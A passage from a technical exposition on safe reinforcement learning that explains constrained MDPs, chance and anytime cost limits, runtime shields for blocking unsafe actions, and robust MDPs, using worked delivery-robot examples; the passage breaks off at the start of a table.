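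The seven types listed by Wachi and colleagues do not include CVaR, limits on the variance of the return, requirements that the agent can always get back to its starting state, or rules in a formal language such as linear temporal logic. Such rules can restrict the order of events, for example by keeping the robot out of a yard until the gate has opened.

A limit on average cost does somewhat restrict how often high-cost runs occur. If costs are never negative and average at most 1, Markov's inequality implies that the cost reaches 100 in at most 1% of runs. The rare-disaster policy reaches that cost in exactly 1% of runs. To guarantee with the same inequality that the cost reaches 5 in at most 5% of runs, the owner would have to limit the average to 0.25. That limit would forbid the steady policy, even though that policy's cost never reaches 5.

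### From a chance constraint to expected failures

The joint chance constraint covers all steps of a run together. The union bound relates it to the separate steps:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of unsafe visits}\big].$$

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips on the long route, with free repair after each failure. The expected number of failures is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.10$, and the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.0956$. The expected number is larger because it counts a run with two failures twice.

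A planner can therefore replace a chance constraint with a limit on expected visits, which fits into an ordinary constrained MDP. According to Wachi and colleagues, Masahiro Ono and colleagues used this approach in 2015 for space exploration. The replacement is safe but stricter than necessary. If the owner permits a failure probability of 0.096 over ten trips, the long route meets the chance constraint, but its expected number of failures exceeds the replacement limit. Over 100 trips the expected number is 1.00, so the union bound gives no information, while the true probability of failure is 0.634.

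Wachi and colleagues state this result for limits on expected cost at each step, but their proof is for the expected number of visits without discounting. The argument extends to limits at each step if those limits add up to the permitted probability, such as 0.01 for each of ten trips. It fails with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the expected discounted number of failures over ten long trips is about 0.02, well below the actual failure probability.

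The result also depends on how the model counts visits. If the robot stays in *failed* for the rest of the run and the model counts every step there, the expected count over ten trips is 0.53. If the model counts only the first entry, the expected count equals the failure probability, 0.0956.

This works in any finite model if the state records whether the run has already entered an unsafe state. The linear program for constrained MDPs can then handle the chance constraint without the union bound.

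Wachi and colleagues describe joint chance constraints as quite challenging to solve directly. In a small model with known probabilities, they are difficult mainly when they limit an accumulated amount, such as "at most 5 units of damage in 95% of runs". The planner must then track the damage so far, which can take far more than two values.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

An agent that must keep its total cost within a budget in every run can do so one step at a time if it knows how much of the budget is left. Let $b_t$ be the remaining budget at step $t$, starting from $b_0 = d$. After a cost of $c_t$, it becomes

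$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

If costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when every $c_t$ is at most $b_t$. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the rule is plain subtraction. With a budget of 5 and three costs of 2, it gives:

| Step | Remaining budget | Next cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No |

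With a discount factor of 0.5, the remaining budget before each action would be 5, 6 and 8, so the agent could take all three. The discounted total is $2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$, although the costs add up to 6. Physical budgets such as fuel therefore call for undiscounted costs, since delaying a trip doesn't add fuel to the tank.

Once the state includes the remaining budget, the planner can solve an ordinary MDP in which some actions are unavailable. Wachi and colleagues base this link between total and per-step limits partly on Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Aivar Sootla and colleagues. They list it as guaranteeing safety after training converges, but not during training.

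A planner that checks only the next cost can leave the robot unable to finish its trips. Suppose the robot has 5 units of charge for three trips, where a long trip uses 2 units and a short trip uses 1. After two long trips, it has only enough charge for a short one. If the short route closes in the afternoon, the robot can't make the third trip, even though both earlier trips were within budget. Planning backwards from the end avoids such dead ends if the planner gives them a value of minus infinity.

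### Can step limits replace a limit on the average?

Wachi and colleagues claim that a limit on expected total cost can also be transformed into limits on the expected cost at each step. Their definition requires the new limits to allow exactly the same policies as the original constraint. In their proof, each step's limit is the average remaining budget at that step. But this average depends on the policy, whereas the step limits in their classification are fixed numbers.

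Fixed numbers are not enough. Suppose each of two steps offers a choice between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 1.

1. A cost of 1 and then 0 is within the budget, so the first step's limit must be at least 1.
2. A cost of 0 and then 1 is also within the budget, so the second step's limit must be at least 1.
3. These step limits also allow a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

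With discounting, the last total is $1+\gamma$, which is still over the budget. So the survey's conclusion that expected step limits are the more general form doesn't hold as stated.

The same example rules out fixed step limits for an almost-sure budget. But there the agent can calculate its remaining budget from its own past costs, so adding this number to the state solves the problem. It can't calculate the *average* remaining budget this way, because that depends on all the other runs, which it can't observe.

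McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, finds a step-by-step form that does work for averages. The agent carries a budget $b$ for its expected cost from now on. When it chooses an action, it also chooses a budget $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, subject to

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

For example, if the rover's expected damage is limited to 5, its budget can be 8 in the state after a bad reading and 2 in the state after a good one, since $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. For the rare-disaster policy, a budget of 1 divides into 100 for the disaster and 0 for everything else.

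If the planner replaces the weighted sum with the maximum over all possible next states, the formula describes an almost-sure limit. The rare-disaster policy then needs a starting budget of 100.

### Limits that must hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a requirement that the accumulated cost never exceeds the budget $B$ at any point in any run:

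$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\, \sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le B \;\text{ for every } t \Big] = 1.$$

If costs are never negative, the accumulated cost is highest at the end, so this *anytime* constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the undiscounted total. The two differ when an action can restore part of the budget. McMahan and Zhu note that a car "cannot run on expected or future gas". If a car starts with 5 units of fuel, needs 2 units for each of three steps and then refuels by 2, its total cost is 4, which is within the limit of 5, but it runs out during the third step, before it reaches the fuel station.

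When the total cost must never exceed a budget, a policy has to take the accumulated cost into account to do well. Suppose a robot has 4 units of charge, and its first trip uses 1 unit in light traffic or 3 in heavy traffic. It can then stop or take a well-paid job that uses 3 units. If its policy depends only on place and time, it must always stop, because the job would sometimes need more charge than is left. If the policy also depends on the remaining charge, the robot can take the job whenever traffic was light. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring the accumulated cost can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

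An agent that must stay within budget on every run does not need to randomise. If a randomised policy always stays within budget, it does so however its coin tosses land, so the agent can choose the outcome with the highest value. Some deterministic policy that tracks the accumulated cost is therefore always optimal, unlike in the constrained MDP, where the robot had to toss a coin between its routes.

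Finding this policy is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are whole numbers known in advance. The reason is again the knapsack problem. Suppose the robot has 5 units of charge and can accept or refuse each of three jobs:

| Job | Charge used | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 |

The best selection is job C alone, for a reward of 8. If the limit applied only to average use, the robot could always take job C and take job A half the time, for an average reward of 9.50. That plan is easy to find, but it needs 6 units half the time, and the battery holds only 5.

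McMahan and Zhu prove that even finding a policy that satisfies two or more anytime constraints is NP-hard. One constraint can keep a total from going above some number while another keeps it from ending below that number. The planner then has to find a selection that adds up to exactly that number, which is itself a classic NP-hard problem.

### What a planner can approximate

The exact method of McMahan and Zhu starts with no accumulated cost and works forward, adding each pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach safely. An action is available only if every cost it might incur keeps the total within the budget. The planner then solves the resulting MDP by the usual backward induction.

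The running time depends on how many different totals can occur. The method is fast when costs are small whole numbers, because many selections then have the same total. It can be slow if costs have many decimal places, since each selection may have its own total. With random costs, a problem of only 15 steps took about a minute.

To reduce the number of totals, the planner can round each cost down to a multiple of some unit. With a unit of $\varepsilon/H$, the recorded total over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$ too low. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. With 30 yes-or-no choices, costs of at most 2 and a permitted excess of 0.5, the planner considers at most about 3,600 totals instead of up to about a billion. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, a version that allowed an excess of 10% of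 the budget solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

An owner who can't accept any excess can run the same method with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$. The policy then never exceeds $B$, but it may earn much less. With a budget of 4, the robot can take job C for a reward of 8. With a budget of 3.99 it can't, and its best option is job B for a reward of 4.

McMahan extends approximation to expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints, and to versions of each that apply throughout the run. The method rounds the budgets that the agent passes to future states and divides them among those states one at a time. It finds a policy with at least the optimal reward that exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$, in polynomial time if the costs are not too large. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for chance constraints, more than a decade after researchers introduced them. The method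 can also combine limits of different kinds and find deterministic policies under several average limits, which is intractable if the policy must meet those limits exactly.

With chance constraints, the permitted excess applies to the probability as well as the budget. A policy that should exceed budget $B$ with probability at most $\delta$ may instead exceed $B + \varepsilon$ with probability up to $\delta + \varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the permitted probability becomes eleven times as high. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 would lower the permitted probability to 0.0011, but it multiplies the bound on running time by at least a million, since the bound for one constraint grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128. The number of constraints also has to stay small, because the problem becomes NP-hard again if that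 number grows with the size of the model.

### Limits on the cost still to come

An anytime constraint looks back at the accumulated cost. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected *future* cost after everything that may already have happened:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} c(s_k,a_k) \;\Big|\; s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t \Big] \le \theta(s_t).$$

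The limit $\theta(s_t)$ depends on the current state, and the condition must hold after every history that can occur under the policy. For the rover, the designer can include the reading in the state and set the limit to 5 everywhere. The rover then has to avoid tunnel A after a bad reading, because its expected damage there would be 8.

Again, the best policy may need memory. In an example adapted from Gan and Mandal, a robot starts at a school or a warehouse with equal probability and then reaches the same crossing. There it can wait, with no reward or cost, or cross, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at the school and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy has to wait, because crossing would break the limit at the school. A policy that remembers the starting place can cross when the robot started at the warehouse, for an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

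Finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, even approximately and with small violations allowed. Gan and Mandal prove this with a logic puzzle in which each variable is a state, and its single rule for choosing an action has to suit every clause that leads there. Allowing memory removes the conflict, because the policy can act differently for each clause. The more general problem is therefore easier. For a fixed discount factor, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time:

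1. For each state, start with all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that the discount factor allows.
2. Keep only the pairs whose cost is within the state's limit and that the agent can produce with some choice of action probabilities and some remaining pair for each next state.
3. Repeat until no more pairs drop out.

The agent starts with the highest-reward pair as its target. At each step, it calculates action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state. The target contains all the information the agent needs about the past.

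The algorithm rounds pairs to a grid to make the procedure finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 and a permitted violation of 0.2, the grid has about four million points per state. Each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid. The published code avoids checking every grid point, but its demonstration has only four states and five actions.

These limits would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money, since the 30% limit on being broke would apply again after the win. They wouldn't help the agent in Haviv's example, which has to give up income because of a region it never entered. Extra limits can only rule out policies, and that agent's original limit is already too tight.

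Limits on expected cost in each state still allow the delivery robot to choose its route by tossing a weighted coin. Suppose each route's cost is its failure probability, 10% for the short route and 1% for the long one, and the limit at the depot is 5%. If the robot takes the short route with probability 4/9, its expected cost before the toss is exactly 5%. The next limit applies in the state after the trip, so after the toss, the robot can take the short route at a 10% risk without breaking a limit. An owner who objects has to include the result of the toss in the state or limit the risk of each action separately.

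## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent runs?

A shield filters an agent's actions without changing its policy. It uses a model of the environment to check each action the agent proposes, then either passes the action on or replaces it with a safer one. The shield doesn't need the reward function or information about how the agent makes decisions, so the same shield can be used with a lookup table, a neural network or an agent that is still learning.

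### The smallest achievable failure probability

The basic construction has three steps:

1. For each state $s$, compute $F_{\min}(s)$, the smallest probability of ever reaching a failure state that any policy can achieve from $s$.
2. Mark an action as safe if it preserves this minimum.
3. Whenever the agent proposes any other action, replace it with a safe one.

$F_{\min}$ equals 1 in failure states. Elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

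$$F_{\min}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{\min}(s'),$$

and an action is safe if it attains the minimum on the right.

Over ten trips, the delivery robot's lowest possible probability of failure, $F_{\min}$, is 9.6%, which it achieves by always taking the long route. Taking the short route once would raise the probability to 17.8%, so only the long route is safe. If the robot can also stay at the depot, $F_{\min}$ is zero and only staying is safe. If it has to keep delivering until it fails, failure is certain on both routes, so $F_{\min}$ is 1 and the shield blocks neither route.

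In this last case, value iteration from a starting guess of zero gives a misleading answer. After $n$ rounds it gives the smallest probability of failing within $n$ steps, which is 63% after 100 rounds, although the true probability of eventually failing is 100%. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound, while a guarantee needs an upper bound, so they use variants of the algorithm that provide one.

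### Shields that allow no risk

Suppose the permitted failure probability is zero, and the agent starts in a state where $F_{\min}$ is zero. The shield then has two properties, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, take as the standard for all shields:

- Every policy is safe once the shield filters its actions.
- The shield never disturbs a policy that was already safe.

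The first property holds because a safe action leads only to states where $F_{\min}$ is again zero, and none of these is a failure state. (These states play the same role as the viability kernel.) The second holds because a blocked action can lead to a state from which every policy has a positive probability of failure. Any policy that would actually take this action therefore has a positive failure probability too, so it was not safe.

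*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. A filter that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

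Alshiekh and colleagues write such requirements in linear temporal logic, restricted to rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps. They turn the rules and a rough model of the environment into a game. The environment chooses the next observation, the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins if it never breaks a rule. The shield allows the actions that keep the game in states from which the agent can still force a win. The game must include the possible observations, but not their probabilities. For the water tank, it has 602 states, which also record how long ago the valve moved.

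The designer can place the shield before the agent, where it lists the allowed actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe proposals. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that has finished training. If the shield is used during training, the designer has to decide how to score a proposal that it replaced. Penalizing the proposal teaches the agent to avoid it, but does not guarantee that the final policy will never make it. Giving the proposal the reward earned by its replacement leaves the agent no reason to avoid it. With either method, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

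In a driving simulation, Alshiekh and colleagues found that an agent without a shield still crashed at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In one grid world, however, most shielded agents settled on a suboptimal path. The exception was an agent that ranked three actions at each step, so the shield could pick the first safe one, and that received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

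### From permissive strategies to shields

The idea of restricting a learner in advance is older than this use of the word "shield". In 2015, Junges and colleagues computed *permissive* strategies, which give a set of allowed actions for each state instead of a single action. A permissive strategy is safe if the agent stays within the failure limit whichever allowed actions it chooses. The agent can then learn the costs of its actions by trying only those the strategy allows.

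Safe policies don't always combine into a safe permissive strategy, which can allow more than one action at each decision. In one example, the agent makes two decisions and the failure probability must not exceed 0.3. Taking the riskier action both times gives a failure probability of 0.36, and every other combination is within the limit. Each risky action therefore belongs to some safe policy, but a strategy that allows both also allows the unsafe combination.

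Listing the forbidden combinations of decisions doesn't scale. Junges and colleagues construct models in which $n$ decisions lead to at least $2^{n/2}$ minimal forbidden combinations, over a million for 40 decisions. Their method uses a constraint solver to find one safe permissive strategy, lets the agent learn within it, then excludes the learned policy and repeats. For the robot that must avoid a janitor, the first strategy already contained a policy with the lowest possible cost, 88.6. In a model of a remote explorer with 1,495 states, the first strategy gave a cost of 163.1 and the seventh 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9.

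Also in 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a finished system to enforce safety while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues brought this idea to reinforcement learning. They stress, as an advantage over the method of Junges and colleagues, that the work of building a shield depends on the safety rules and a very abstract model, not on details of the environment that are irrelevant to safety. For example, the water-tank shield needs no information about how much energy the heater uses, although the agent has to learn this to do its job.

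### Why a threshold on each action is not enough

A shield that permits no risk can block almost everything, as it does when the delivery robot is free to stay at the depot. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a more permissive version, which allows an action if

$$\delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{\min}(s') \le F_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an action may at most double the smallest achievable failure probability.

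Heck and colleagues show that a threshold shield gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. Their example works like a trip with three crossings. At the first two, the robot can wait safely for a green light or cross on red and fail with probability 0.10. The third crossing has no light and always carries a risk of 0.10. If the robot waits at both lights, its failure probability is 0.10. Crossing on red once raises this to $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.19$, which is less than double, so the shield allows it at both lights. A robot that crosses on red twice fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which is more than double.

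If the owner's limit is 0.2, the robot may cross on red at either light but not at both. A shield that checks each crossing separately can't enforce this, because whether the robot may cross on red at the second light depends on whether it crossed on red at the first. With twenty such lights before the last crossing, the same threshold would let the failure probability reach 89%.

The threshold shield can also be too strict. Where $F_{\min}$ is zero, any multiple of it is zero, so the shield allows no risk. An additive version, which permits a fixed increase over $F_{\min}$, avoids this problem but still does not account for the risks the agent has already taken.

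### No shield can be both safe and undisturbing

Remembering the past helps with the crossings but doesn't solve the general problem. Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield with both properties of the classical one.

In one example, a fair coin flip determines which of two states the agent enters. In each state, the agent can take a safe action or a fatal one, and the limit on the failure probability is 0.5.

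| Policy | After heads | After tails | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fatal | Safe | 0.5 |
| B | Safe | Fatal | 0.5 |
| C | Fatal | Fatal | 1 |

1. Policy A is within the limit, so an undisturbing shield has to allow the fatal action after heads.
2. Policy B is also within the limit, so the shield has to allow the fatal action after tails.
3. The shield has access only to the current run. After heads, policies A and C have produced the same history and propose the same action. After tails, the same is true of B and C.
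4. The shield therefore lets policy C run unchanged, and C fails every time.

A shield that blocks the fatal action after either result avoids this, but it interferes with policy A or policy B. Adding a random step before the coin flip extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 5%, the agent fails immediately with probability 2.5%, reaches the coin flip with probability 5%, and otherwise finishes safely. Policies A and B then fail exactly 5% of the time, and policy C fails 7.5% of the time.

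The conflict arises because safety is defined as an average over runs. Policy A counts as safe only because it behaves well when the coin lands tails, much as the rover in the cave could enter a dangerous tunnel because other runs were less risky. To leave policy A undisturbed, the shield must allow an action that is certain to cause failure. Many owners would rather give up the guarantee that the shield never interferes with a safe policy.

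### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield can deal with the missing information by making an assumption about the runs it does not observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in those runs, and their *pessimistic* shield assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

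$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[F_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - F_{\min}(s_k)\big].$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $d_k$ is the agent's choice at that step, which may be randomised. $F_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the failure probability if the agent makes this choice and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the choice if the total is at most the limit minus $F_{\min}$ at the start.

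The pessimistic shield instead adds up incurred safety, the amount by which the agent's choices have reduced the largest possible failure probability, $F_{\max}$. It allows a risky choice only if this total is at least the initial $F_{\max}$ minus the limit.

In the three-crossings example with a limit of 0.2, the robot tosses a fair coin at the first light to decide whether to cross on red. At the start, $F_{\min}$ is 0.10 and $F_{\max}$ is 0.271.

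| Shield | Running total | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Risk: 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.045 | At most 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.1 | Allow |
| Pessimistic | Safety: 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405 | At least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 | Block |

Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on what the robot does at the second light. If it always waits there, its overall failure probability is 0.145, so the pessimistic shield was too strict. If it always crosses on red there, the probability is 0.2305, which is over the limit. The optimistic shield would allow this policy too. Its total at the second light would be 0.0855 if the robot crossed the first on red and 0.09 if it waited. Both are below 0.1, so every run stays within the budget even though the policy as a whole breaks the limit.

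The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through, while the pessimistic shield guarantees safety but may block a safe policy. In the example with the two fatal actions, the optimistic shield lets policy C run, and the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action after both heads and tails.

Safety does not require blocking both, because the shield could allow the fatal action after heads as long as it always blocks it after tails. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. A saturated shield always exists, but it is rarely unique, so somebody has to decide how to divide the permitted risk. Here, for any $p$ between 0 and 1, one saturated shield allows the fatal action with probability up to $p$ after heads and up to $1-p$ after tails.

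Heck and colleagues use the agent's past behaviour to decide which choices the shield should allow. Their method starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it. It adds a choice to the allowed set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit is still within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because allowing early choices can leave too little risk to allow later ones.

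The method can also build the shield while the agent runs, by updating it after each episode. The shield then blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. Updating it mid-episode would be unsafe. After heads, the shield would have room for the fatal action and allow it at once. The same would happen after tails, starting from the same shield, so policy C would again run unchanged.

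### How much the shields block

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a device that manages its battery power (797 states), and drone deliveries on a small grid (1,859 states) and a large one (about 87,000). In each model, they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They used limits of 5%, 10% and 20% for the corridor and 1%, 5% and 20% for the other models.

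The table gives results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%. Each pair of numbers is the failure probability followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model | No shield | Classical | Additive threshold | Optimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, ≈100% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery power | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, ≈100% | 16.5%, ≈100% | 9.7%, 91% |
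| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, ≈100% | 24.2%, ≈100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 20.0%, 74% |

The classical shield kept the failure probability at zero but blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor, even though that agent was already within the limit. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one on every model. The additive threshold was unpredictable. On the large drone grid it met the limit and allowed more than the log-based shield did, but with the battery it let through an agent that failed almost half the time.

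The log-based shield met the limit everywhere and usually allowed more of the agent's choices than any other shield that met it. The version that learned while running was only slightly stricter. The log-based shield's advantage over the classical shield was much smaller at tighter limits. On the small drone grid with a limit of 1%, it allowed 22% of the greedy agent's choices, and the classical shield allowed 21%.

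Heck and colleagues built the log-based shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, but at a limit of 20%, most were nearly as permissive after about 40,000 steps. Even the full log did not help with the random agent on the small drone grid, probably because that agent rarely repeated the same history. At a limit of 20%, a simplified shield that ignored the past allowed 81% of that agent's choices, compared with 72% for the version with memory. In most other cases, ignoring the past made the shield stricter.

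Even the slowest shield in the main comparison handled about 700 choices per second, including simulation time, so speed was not a serious obstacle. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most about 10 for the classical one.

### Letting the agent allocate its own risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall avoid the problem of unobserved runs by asking the agent for more information. Their shield adds a permitted failure probability $q$ to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses a new permitted probability $q_{s'}$ for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

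$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q_{s'} \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{s'} \ge F_{\min}(s').$$

In practice, the shield uses the upper bound on $F_{\min}$. The agent may also randomise between actions, in which case the first condition applies to the average. McMahan divides a budget in the same way to plan under limits on expected cost; here, the cost is the failure probability.

In the example with the two fatal actions, the agent starts with $q = 0.5$ and has to divide it between heads and tails before the coin lands. It can choose 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which permits policy A, or the reverse, which permits policy B. Policy C would need 1 for both, and their average of 1 exceeds 0.5. At the crossings, a robot with a limit of 0.2 that crosses the first light on red has at most 0.111 left if it gets across. Crossing on red again would need 0.19, so it has to wait.

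Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model is safe, and that the best of these policies comes as close to the best safe policy as the precision of the upper bound allows. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a more general setting, that such a shield admits exactly the safe policies.

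This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies to shields that receive only a history and a proposed action. Here, the agent also commits in advance to how much risk it will take in each case. The shield therefore can't be added to an arbitrary finished agent, because the agent has to learn to divide its risk as well as choose actions. A poor division can reduce the agent's reward but not its safety.

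### Is a shield only as good as its model?

A shield's guarantee is wrong if the model understates how often the long route fails. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing a model is the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can tell which actions are unsafe in a state without some model of what the actions do.

The objection is weaker for classical shields than for probabilistic ones. The water-tank shield works for any inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second, whatever the probabilities, so a designer who is unsure can widen the range and accept that the shield will block more actions. But if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. The construction counts behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield stops restricting actions once it detects such behaviour.

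Software can generate the model, at least for simulations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does this from a grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. The user does not have to write or inspect the model. This is convenient where the simulator's code defines the dynamics, but no such code exists for a real street.

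Two recent approaches estimate the transition probabilities from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and estimates the probabilities as the agent explores. This requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how to balance exploration against safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use earlier data to compute a range for each unknown probability and build the shield for the worst case within these ranges. Their guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. In their experiments, a shield based on single best estimates could violate the safety requirement.

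### Shielding or planning with constraints?

The alternative to a shield is to include the safety requirement when computing the policy. *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposed this for requirements written in a probabilistic temporal logic. Such a requirement limits the probability that one condition holds until another becomes true. For example, the designer of a power plant may require at most a one-in-a-billion chance that reactor 3 fails within a certain time while reactors 1 and 2 are still working. Until then, designers had to optimise a policy, check it against such requirements, and, if the policy failed, change the model by hand and start again.

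These requirements don't fit directly into the linear program for constrained MDPs, because the reward is discounted and the failure probability is not. Teichteil-Königsbuch therefore solves a sequence of linear programs in which the discount factor for the requirement approaches 1. The method is limited to policies that depend only on the current state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall note that there may be no optimal policy of this kind when the reward and the constraint have different discount factors.

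In the delivery robot example, planning with the failure limit can earn more than shielding an agent that ignores it. For a single trip with a limit of 5%, the best constrained policy takes the short route with probability 4/9 and earns 8.40. If an agent ignores the limit and always proposes the short route, all the shields of Heck and colleagues that guarantee safety replace it with the long route, and the robot earns 7.92. If the agent proposes the short route with probability 1/2, its failure probability is 5.5%. These shields then replace the whole proposal with the long route, although reducing the probability of the short route to 4/9 would have been enough. The robot can earn 8.40 behind such a shield only if the agent itself proposes an acceptable mixture of the two routes.

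However, planning requires knowing the rewards in advance, and its guarantee covers only the policy it computes. If the owner changes the delivery prices, the planner has to find a new policy, whereas the shield stays the same. A shield also limits the risk while the agent is still learning, when its proposals may be close to random. A shield is the better choice for an owner who has a good model of the dangers but has to discover the rewards by trial and error. If the rewards are also known and the model is small enough to solve, planning with the constraint gives the same guarantee and a higher reward.

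## What happens to a guarantee when the transition probabilities are unknown?

If each trip on the long route fails with probability 0.01, the delivery robot completes ten trips with probability 0.904. If the owner knows only that the failure probability lies between 0.005 and 0.03, the chance of ten successes could be anywhere from 0.737 to 0.951, so the owner can no longer guarantee a chance of at least 0.90. Guarantees from constraints and probabilistic shields can fail in the same way when the designer calculates them from a single set of estimates.

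One response is to plan for the worst case in the range. Another is to collect data to narrow the range, but then the robot has to make trips whose risk is unknown.

### Planning for the worst case

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which designers often estimate poorly. A *robust MDP* replaces the single set of probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every model the designer considers possible. The planner looks for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of these models:

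$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; V^{\pi,P}(s).$$

The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives each pair of state and action its own set of possible probabilities, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

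The maximum over actions is unchanged. The new minimum is the value of each action under its worst probabilities. If the designer gives a range for the probability of each next state, the planner finds this minimum by moving as much probability as the ranges allow to the least valuable outcomes.

Value iteration still works with this extra step in each round. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui define sets by limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For these sets, their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

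Suppose the robot's failure probability is between 0.08 and 0.15 on the short route and between 0.005 and 0.03 on the long one. It delivers until its first failure, with a discount factor of 0.5. A failure loses both today's reward and all later ones, so the worst case is always the highest failure probability:

$$V = \max\{\,8.5 + 0.425V,\;\; 7.76 + 0.485V\,\}.$$

| Route | Value at the original estimates | Value in the worst case |
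|---|---|---|
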